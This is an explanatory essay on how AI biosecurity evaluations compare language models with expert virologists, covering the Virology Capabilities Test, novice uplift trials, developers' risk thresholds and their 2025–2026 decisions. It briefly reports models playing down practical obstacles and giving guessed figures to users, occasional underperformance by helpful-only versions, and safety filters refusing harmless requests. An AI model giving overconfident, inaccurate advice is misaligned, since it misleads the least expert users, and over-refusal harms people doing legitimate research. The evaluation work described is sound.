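# Expert baselines in AI biosecurity evaluations

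## What is an expert baseline, and what else can a model be compared with?

An expert baseline is the score that trained specialists reach on a test. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with the score of a model, or of a person working with a model. In biosecurity, the specialists are biologists, often virologists, and the models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators run these tests out of concern that a model could supply some of the knowledge that once required years of training, and so make a biological weapon easier to develop. Whatever a result is compared with is called a comparator. Besides experts, the comparator can be people who have only the internet, another AI model, or a fixed standard, such as whether a plan would work.

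The choice of baseline affects how large a model's benefit appears. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no laboratory experience the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Participants who could use several leading models got about 28% of the questions right, while those who could only search the web got about 5%. Expert virologists, also working without models, averaged about 22%.

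The people with models scored more than five times as high as the internet-only group. They beat the experts by five or six percentage points, which is a smaller gap but probably a more startling one. They still fell well short of a perfect score, getting nearly three in four questions wrong. They also scored lower than the latest models working without human help, which Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts at 55% to 61%. Those models are newer than most of the ones the participants had, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the people using them.

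### Tests, baselines and control groups

The virology test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, describes benchmarks as easy to repeat, typically automated, and comparable across models. A model that answers the questions itself, without a person as intermediary, is a standalone model. Biologists call work on a computer or on paper "in silico", as opposed to work in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials. In silico tests involve no wet-lab work, but they can include more than answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests AI agents, which are models that work with software tools. Its designers prefer to have a program, rather than a person, grade what the agent produces.

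An expert baseline depends on who took the test and under what rules. The experts in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and their own colleagues. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model from Meta, defines expert performance on a molecular biology test as the median score of biologists who each answered a subset of questions relevant to their expertise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, calls on developers to report how many people made up a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use.

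"Novice" means a participant with little or no training in laboratory biology, but, as with "expert", the cutoff varies between studies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten people who took the written tests came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, half of them from biological fields. A philosopher and a biology undergraduate can therefore both count as novices, but a model might help them by quite different amounts.

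Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that access to a model causes. To measure it, researchers need a control group, which can be similar people doing the same task without the model or the same people doing comparable tasks without it. Most recent studies use an internet-only control group, whose members may search the web but may not use a language model. To enforce this, Zhang and colleagues had their control participants avoid the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' laptops and on the network, and let people read discussion forums but not post questions to them. Four of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional use of AI tools. As AI answers spread through ordinary search engines, an internet-only group arguably represents an older internet than the one people use outside the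 study.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from what it terms real uplift, in which an AI system improves an untrained person's practical skill enough for them to competently carry out a complex technical task. The distinction depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge into muscle memory, know-how held by a coordinated group, and expert judgement that people could in principle write down but usually have not. They also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, from simple manual techniques (days with a supervisor, weeks without) to diagnosing failures that no manual describes (years). Written questions can test an experienced virologist's judgement but not anyone's manual dexterity.

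### Four comparisons

Most published results rest on one of four comparisons.

The cheapest comparison sets a standalone model against experts to test whether it can produce answers that used to require a specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence, charts progress by expressing the best model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the expert baseline, so 100% means parity. This comparison doesn't involve a user, so the score doesn't measure whether an untrained person would know how to ask for an answer or recognise the correct one among several wrong ones.

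An uplift study, in the strict sense, compares novices who have access to a model with novices who don't, to test whether access changes what untrained people can do. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the model rather than to talent or prior schooling. Participants may do the task on a computer or in a wet lab, and the setting matters. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on most of their computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues, who tested participants in a real laboratory, found no significant difference in how many completed the core work.

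A third design compares novices who have a model with experts who don't, to test whether the model makes up for the novices' lack of training. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their benchmarks, and the novices with models outscored the experts on three. This comparison cannot isolate the model's contribution, because the groups differ in both training and access to a model. It also doesn't show that expertise has stopped mattering, since experts with the same tools might have scored higher still.

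A comparison between experts with a model and experts without one tests that possibility. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried this with PhD-level biologists. Those who used its models worked much faster and wrote better laboratory plans than those who had only the internet, but every plan contained errors serious enough to make it fail in practice. The models therefore helped experts do better than those without them, but not well enough to meet the fixed standard of a plan that works.

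Whether an evaluation should study novices or experts depends on which potential attackers are the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes capable people more efficient or enables people who had little knowledge to begin with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that state programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when the user already has specialist staff and advanced facilities. A percentage improvement measured in novices cannot show how much AI would help such a programme.

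Some evaluators instead compare the model with another model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of a model named Beam gave a novice more help with a written plan than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The purpose was to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model could outscore expert virologists and still add little risk if an equally good model were already available online. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says that its model performed roughly as well as human experts on a molecular biology test but no better than similarly capable open-source models, which makes the expert-level result less worrying.

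### From an idea to a weapon

Scores on a biology test matter for security only insofar as the tested skills contribute to the longer process of a biological attack. Public policy reports divide this process slightly differently. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, said in a RAND interview that an attacker would have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The Frontier Model Forum adds ideation at the start and a stage after release in which an attacker tries to amplify the harm. Five broad stages are enough here: planning, acquiring materials, making, testing and release.

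A written test measures planning most directly, since planning consists largely of knowing things and reasoning about them. It measures making and testing only in part, because someone can answer a question about why an experiment failed without having run it. The virology test consists of such questions. A test can also cover what a person knows about suppliers and the rules for acquiring materials, but not whether that person could pay for the goods or receive them unnoticed. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that access to a well-equipped laboratory is one of the obstacles sceptics stress most, and that developers' evaluations address it marginally at best. They also give the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have such access.

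Release gets less attention than the laboratory stages. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations concern the design and production of a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, told the publication that the operational side is less well understood. The omission could matter. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but released it so badly that far fewer people died than might have. Help with one stage makes a completed attack more likely only to the extent that the attacker was struggling with that stage.

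This is also a reason not to put all uplift figures on one scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from written benchmarks with those from wet-lab studies. It recommends that evaluators take separate measurements for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure.

### Why every evaluation uses a proxy

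Governments and developers want to know whether a given model makes a successful biological attack more likely. Nobody can safely test this directly, and there are legal risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The results can also be hazardous, since a detailed account of where a model helped would be useful to someone planning an attack. Legal caution extends even to preliminary work. Hindustan Times describes a Microsoft team that designed modified DNA sequences on a computer to test DNA suppliers' screening, but never made any of them to see whether they were viable. The team had heard that doing so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

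Biological attacks are too rare for observation to fill the gap. Transformer notes that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest such attack in modern American history, even though the country trains nearly 10,000 biological and biomedical PhDs a year. Even an actual attack might not settle the matter. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that the first offenders to use AI would probably be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help. Investigators would then have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, which is hard to prove about any single event.

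Evaluators therefore measure a proxy, something observable that they hope tracks what they cannot observe. A benchmark replaces laboratory work with questions and, when a model takes it alone, also leaves out the user. An uplift study has real users, but they are recruited volunteers or paid staff working on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures similar to the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Cost and time push evaluators towards the more distant proxies. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. Developers also release new models faster than anyone can repeat a laboratory trial.

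A proxy can overstate or understate uplift. Ho and Berg observe that even a wet-lab study may overstate it if the stand-in task is too easy or if the researchers provide a working laboratory that an attacker would have to assemble alone. The study may also understate it, because a volunteer has a few weeks and no particular reason to persist, while a determined attacker could have years.

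## Why do developers and evaluators measure models against experts?

An expert baseline is a sensible proxy for risk only if a lack of expertise is what keeps most people from making a biological weapon. The reasoning is roughly that few people have the expertise the work requires, and a model that advises as well as an expert can stand in for one, so more people could attempt what only specialists could attempt before.

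### The argument from scarce expertise

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the published research, cites an estimate that only 30,000 people worldwide have both the relevant skills and access to the materials. The size of this group matters because very few people want to kill on a large scale. If one person in a million would try when able, a purely illustrative rate, the expected number of attackers would be 0.03 among 30,000 people and 30 among 30 million.

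This calculation assumes that specialists are as inclined to violence as anyone else, and that expertise is the only thing other people lack. If they also lack money, equipment or materials, an expert's advice will turn far fewer of them into capable attackers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the material obstacles have shrunk, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard kits and equipment easier to get. If that is right, know-how accounts for more of the remaining difficulty.

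A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure how scarce expertise is or how much that scarcity matters. The control group in a laboratory uplift study provides better evidence. If untrained people with only the internet can complete the tasks, expertise was less of a barrier than assumed. Anthropic gives this as one reason for co-sponsoring a large laboratory trial.

The idea that a model can stand in for an expert combines two claims. The first is that the model knows what the expert knows, which a standalone comparison can test. The second is that an untrained person can get this knowledge out of the model and act on it, which requires an uplift study to test. Anthropic compares a model's knowledge with that of experts for the first claim, and its usefulness with that of the internet, the most accessible alternative, for the second.

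Testing a model cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, because that depends on what they want. Anthropic says governments know more than companies about the plans and intentions of potential attackers.

Expert baselines also make raw scores easier to interpret. If expert virologists average little more than 20% on a virology test, a model's score of 40% is strong, though it would look weak without that comparison.

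### Ruling out and ruling in

Comparisons with experts are much better for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for showing that it has one. A model that does far worse than specialists on written questions is unlikely to replace a specialist in the real task, which is harder. A model that does better has one of several things the task requires, but may lack the others. Ho and Berg likewise regard poor benchmark results as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and strong results as highly ambiguous.

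Even a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tested the model at full strength. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like ignorance if the scoring rule counts it as a wrong answer. For this reason Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model when it is released.)

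Unequal conditions can also make a model look less capable than it is. When the research organisation FutureHouse compared models with biologists on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the biologists could use tools and the models could not, so some of the models' shortfall may have come from the set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers with long experience of using models. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

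A finding that models lack expert-level knowledge goes out of date. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Anyone who had ruled out expert-level knowledge in 2021 would have needed to test again well before the end of that period.

Luca Righetti, a researcher who has written on tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in 2024 that decision-makers would get stuck because a model's failure on a test is reassuring, while a pass only leads to a harder test. He imagined the head of an AI company whose model does as well as PhD students on hard biology questions. Sceptics reply that knowing facts is different from making a protocol work, so the company commissions a test of troubleshooting. If the model passes, the sceptics can say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it. If it then helps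 beginners in a laboratory, they can say that the laboratory tasks were too easy. Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions, and that nobody would have a test ready that could persuade them if the models were in fact dangerous.

Righetti proposed starting from the test that would convince a sceptic and working backwards. Researchers would randomly assign people without expertise to work with an AI mentor or with only the internet, and ask them to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills alone. Those who succeeded would receive a large payment. Righetti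 accepted that the organisers might have to change the design for safety, for instance by having an expert supervise or by giving the most sensitive steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has some of these features, including random assignment and an internet-only group, but its participants did not have to set up their own laboratory. Even with the full version, people could disagree about what the results meant. Righetti himself asked whether a 5% success rate would warrant drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. And if most people in both groups succeeded, the study would find little uplift but would also show that amateurs could do the task without the model. That would be alarming, but restricting the model would do little about it. I think agreeing in advance on what each result would mean is the more valuable half of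 his proposal, because it can be done for cheaper tests too.

### What the developers' thresholds refer to

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, committing to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI calls its main biological threshold "High" and the one above it "Critical". Anthropic's first scheme centred on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches a given level of ability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic uses two thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" (CCLs).

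| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible | Role of experts in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the whole process through connected equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | The expert is the user |
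| Anthropic, ASL-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | The specialist is the standard |
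| Google DeepMind, CCL-1, as Ho and Berg summarise it | People with few resources and a moderate science background | Meaningfully greater ability to cause harm | None |

The thresholds that developers have acted on concern novices, and their definitions don't mention experts. A model could cross one of these thresholds without matching a specialist if novices need somewhat less than specialist-level advice. It could also outscore specialists without crossing one if novices can't use its answers. An expert baseline is therefore indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed these thresholds, and a score just below the baseline is weak evidence that it hasn't.

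Anthropic's criterion for CB-2, by contrast, is whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic means a small number of world-leading experts, so beating the average virologist on a written test is not enough to meet the standard.

An earlier definition of the threshold, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.7, required a model to significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to the technology site AllThings.How. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A model that saves an expert team months of work but cannot replace any of its members might meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

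### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which include automated filters that block a narrow class of dangerous information. It called the step precautionary and did not claim that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model.

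Comparisons with experts removed one reason for confidence. Anthropic says that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them. Anthropic also had evidence from an uplift trial, in which participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude as well as the internet scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and their plans had fewer critical failures, but the improvement fell short of the fivefold mark Anthropic had set for significant additional risk. The trial bears more directly on the threshold than the virology scores do because it involved people trying to use the model.

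OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. In April it had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI again acted as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice such help, and it took the same position on GPT-5 in August. Its models at that time outscored the median expert on its biology tests but struggled to reach a stricter mark based on experts' consensus answers, and neither result could establish whether the models would meaningfully help a novice.

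### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

A few weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, the research organisation Epoch AI published a review by Ho and Berg of what eight developers had disclosed about their biological evaluations. The reviewers found no information from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether they had run any. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

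Most of the public benchmarks were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Of the three most widely used, only the Virology Capabilities Test still had room for higher scores. Anthropic had described that test as saturated too, on the grounds that its model exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score by any model was then 43.8%. On a very hard test, the expert average can be far below the maximum score.

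Ho and Berg also questioned what some of the saturated benchmarks had measured. In one, models had to find errors that the designers had inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. They considered the virology test much more informative, because its questions concern practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They thought that beating experts on it lent some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they remained wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions at all.

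Secrecy was the main problem with the evaluations that were not public benchmarks. Anthropic had disclosed more than any other developer but had not published the rubric for its uplift trial or explained where its risk thresholds came from. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk threshold for any individual evaluation. Some of this secrecy guards against misuse, but Ho and Berg noted that developers also left out facts that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores. Outsiders were being asked to trust results they could not check, from developers who have an incentive to find little risk because finding more would oblige them to slow down or add safeguards.

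The review still found ASL-3 largely justified, because Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer tell whether its model was dangerous. Weak tests would be a serious problem for a developer claiming that its model was dangerous, or that it was safe. Ho and Berg thought the evaluations made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that nothing in them ruled this out, but they did not think the evidence was strong.

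### When every new model beats the expert mark

By 2026, Anthropic had little left to decide about novices, because it treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards to all of them. It still calls a score on the virology test "notable" if it reaches the expert average, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both score more than two and a half times that average. Anthropic also says it may examine a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. The harder question is now whether a model has reached CB-2.

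Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and it thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be weaker than Mythos 5 and below CB-2, despite Opus 5's strong test scores. On a task that involved predicting and designing RNA sequences, its average beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. It also scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests overall, and slightly better on some.

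The reasons came from watching the models do longer tasks. Anthropic had Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each plan a 24-hour protein-design project for a harmless purpose, with a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt. In another it produced none because it got stuck checking its own work. These were only three runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. Anthropic had put stricter biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable needed them if Opus 5 did not.

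For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic again used human experts, this time mainly as judges. Specialists worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 1 corresponds to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 to a world-leading expert whose insights few others could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which corresponds to saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. Among the chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0.

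The experts' comments may matter more than their ratings. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to question its advice caught more of these errors, while the others carried them forward. This problem, which a virology exam would not reveal, weakens the claim that a model can stand in for an expert, because the people who most need a substitute are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

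Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. According to the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic still applied its expanded biology safeguards to both models.

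These judgements depend on the opinions of small panels, which other researchers cannot easily reproduce. Relying on them fits a wider change in Anthropic's policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 as putting less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This change is probably unavoidable once models pass most of the concrete tests, but it leaves outsiders with fewer fixed criteria for checking a developer's decision.

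### Does precaution need a proven threat?

Peppin and colleagues, researchers from universities, research institutes and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, object to an earlier step in the argument. They argue that determining whether a model increases biological risk requires a sound threat model, meaning an account of how the model would lead to harm, and a robust way to test it. They found neither in the literature up to 2024.

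Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One had no internet-only group. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found no statistically significant uplift over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or the statistical significance. The reviewers' more basic criticism was that all four studies concerned access to information, and nobody had shown empirically how better access changes the chance of a completed attack. They recommended studying the whole process of carrying out an attack before basing policy on one step, but added that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

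Part of this is now out of date, because Anthropic's 2025 trial found a large difference on much the same kind of planning task where the earlier studies had found none. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. The complaint about the missing link still applies, because a better written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

The usual reply is that precaution does not require proof. Anthropic places biological risk among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and says that its staff disagree about how large the risk is. On this view, safeguards are worth having if the expected harm they prevent outweighs the burden they impose, which can be true even when an attack is unlikely. A developer that waited for a demonstrated chain from model to attack might not have that evidence until an attack had happened.

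The reply is persuasive for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. It doesn't establish how much precaution is enough, and the burden falls partly on people doing legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% so that fewer harmless requests would be refused, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Filters can be adjusted in this way when they prove too strict. Withholding a model or halting development would be far more burdensome, and "we could not rule it out" is a weak justification for decisions of that size. Righetti wanted a more demanding test for these decisions, and the gap identified by Peppin and colleagues matters most for them.

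## How have models scored against experts on written tests?

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) still test their new models on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose expert baseline is better documented than most. A model first outscored the median virologist on it in 2024, and the leading models now score two to three times the expert average. Models have also outscored experts on most other written biology tests with published human scores, but in a few cases the result depends on the question format or on how evaluators count refusals.

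### How SecureBio built the virology test

SecureBio designed the VCT to measure whether a model can give the kind of advice that a virologist often seeks from a more experienced colleague when an experiment fails. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. The questions cover virology methods that could be used for harm as well as good, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

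Sixty-eight working virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six. It recruited many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing who the other was. Finally, people without the expertise tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio discarded the ones they could answer. This process eliminated more than a third of the submissions.

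The last filter makes the test a better measure of knowledge that is hard to look up, but it also means that people with only the internet do badly partly by design. So the 5% score of the internet-only novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show how much the web helps with virology questions in general.

The questions can be open-ended or multiple-choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with four to ten statements after each scenario. The person or model taking the test earns credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. This rule, called exact-match scoring, partly explains why even specialists get low scores.

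### What "better than 94% of experts" means

For the human baseline, 36 virologists answered questions in their declared specialties. None of them had written or reviewed the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published when the test came out. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

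Those two figures come from different sets of questions, since o3 answered all 322 and each virologist answered only a selection. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on just the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. That is 34 of the 36 people in the baseline, with each person accounting for nearly three percentage points.

SecureBio tailored the questions to the methods each virologist considered themselves best at, so 22.1% is probably higher than a typical virologist would score on the full test. For someone who needs advice across several areas of virology, the percentile would understate the difference between a model and a single expert.

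Small selections of questions also make individual experts' scores unreliable. In an extreme case in 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored all but one expert on a newer test of rare biological knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions. A percentile counts this expert's score the same as one based on many more answers.

### Why virologists lost on their own ground

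SecureBio had not expected individual virologists to do so badly. It explains that the correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how well someone can identify the expert consensus. A model has learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field. SecureBio thinks it has absorbed something like the combined view of hundreds of specialists, whereas each person in the baseline could draw only on their own experience.

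If this is right, a high score shows that a model gives the advice a group of specialists would agree on. That is useful to anyone with a failed experiment, because the consensus is usually a good place to start. The score doesn't show that the virologists were worse at virology, because one who gave a different answer may have been wrong or may have been describing what works in their own laboratory, and the scoring rule counts both as errors.

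Some evidence from OpenAI fits the idea that the score depends on what a model has read. The company gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, extra training in biology but none aimed specifically at virology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as the general model it was built from on every biological risk test except SecureBio's virology questions. This is only one model, but if the VCT mainly measured general skill in biology, the extra training should have helped.

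The lead over virologists predates the "reasoning" models that developers introduced in late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. SecureBio later found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024 before the test existed, outscored the median virologist.

### The scores since then

The best scores have risen by more than 20 percentage points since o3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and found that it outscored every virologist in the baseline on the questions that virologist had answered. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. Developers have since reported higher scores for their own models, the highest being 67.4% in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. That is above the 55% to 61% that Hindustan Times gave for the latest models.

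| Who or what took the test | Score on the VCT | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average on tailored questions | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
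| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI |

The order near the bottom of the table is uncertain because the developers ran the test in different ways. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of each model, including the helpful-only version. OpenAI tested a version of Astra that refuses some questions, so it also gives a second score that counts those refusals as correct answers. SpaceXAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. Anthropic also recently updated its version of the test to work with the reasoning settings of newer models, though it considers the old and new results comparable.

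Small differences in score mean little. The three-point gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 amounts to about ten questions. The gap between the models and the virologists is much larger than any of these uncertainties.

Developers disagree about what such a score should trigger. Anthropic uses the virologists' average as its mark, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile virologist's score. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 has the highest score, but the company says the model falls below its safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge and would give limited practical help to someone already trained.

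AI Frontiers objected to high thresholds in 2025, arguing that virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm but would not count as a concern under some company thresholds, because they score lower than the models. This is a good objection to any developer that treats a score well above the expert average as reassuring in itself. It is weaker as an argument that every model above the average is dangerous, because virologists also have manual skill and laboratory access.

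### The other tests with human scores

Most of the other tests cover laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's collection of tests of everyday research skills. Its questions present common published protocols with serious errors added and describe the result of following them, and the person or model has to say how to fix the procedure. Experts averaged 79% on the multiple-choice version, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 78%, according to AI Frontiers. On BioLP-bench, a harder test about common protocols, o4-mini scored 34% and experts scored 38%.

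OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench to avoid Ho and Berg's objection to tests built on published protocols. It asked scientists with doctorates to write down protocols they had used, and to change at least several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols about a realistic mistake and the failure it would cause. Twelve other scientists with doctorates provided the human scores.

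OpenAI also uses 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions that it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They cover tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at each stage of making a biological weapon. Some have answers that a person could learn only from people in the field, and others only by trying the procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has a separate biology section, by contrast tests theoretical knowledge that could be useful for making weapons.

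| Test | What it asks | Who the humans were | Human score | Latest model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | What went wrong in a virology experiment, or what to do next | 36 virologists, each on their own specialties | 22.1% (average) | Grok 4.6: 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | How to fix an error in a common published protocol | Experts | 79% (average) | o3: 78% (April 2025) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | The same, with no answers to choose from | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience | 54% (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals as correct |
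| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting common laboratory protocols | Experts | 38% (average) | o4-mini: 34% (April 2025) |
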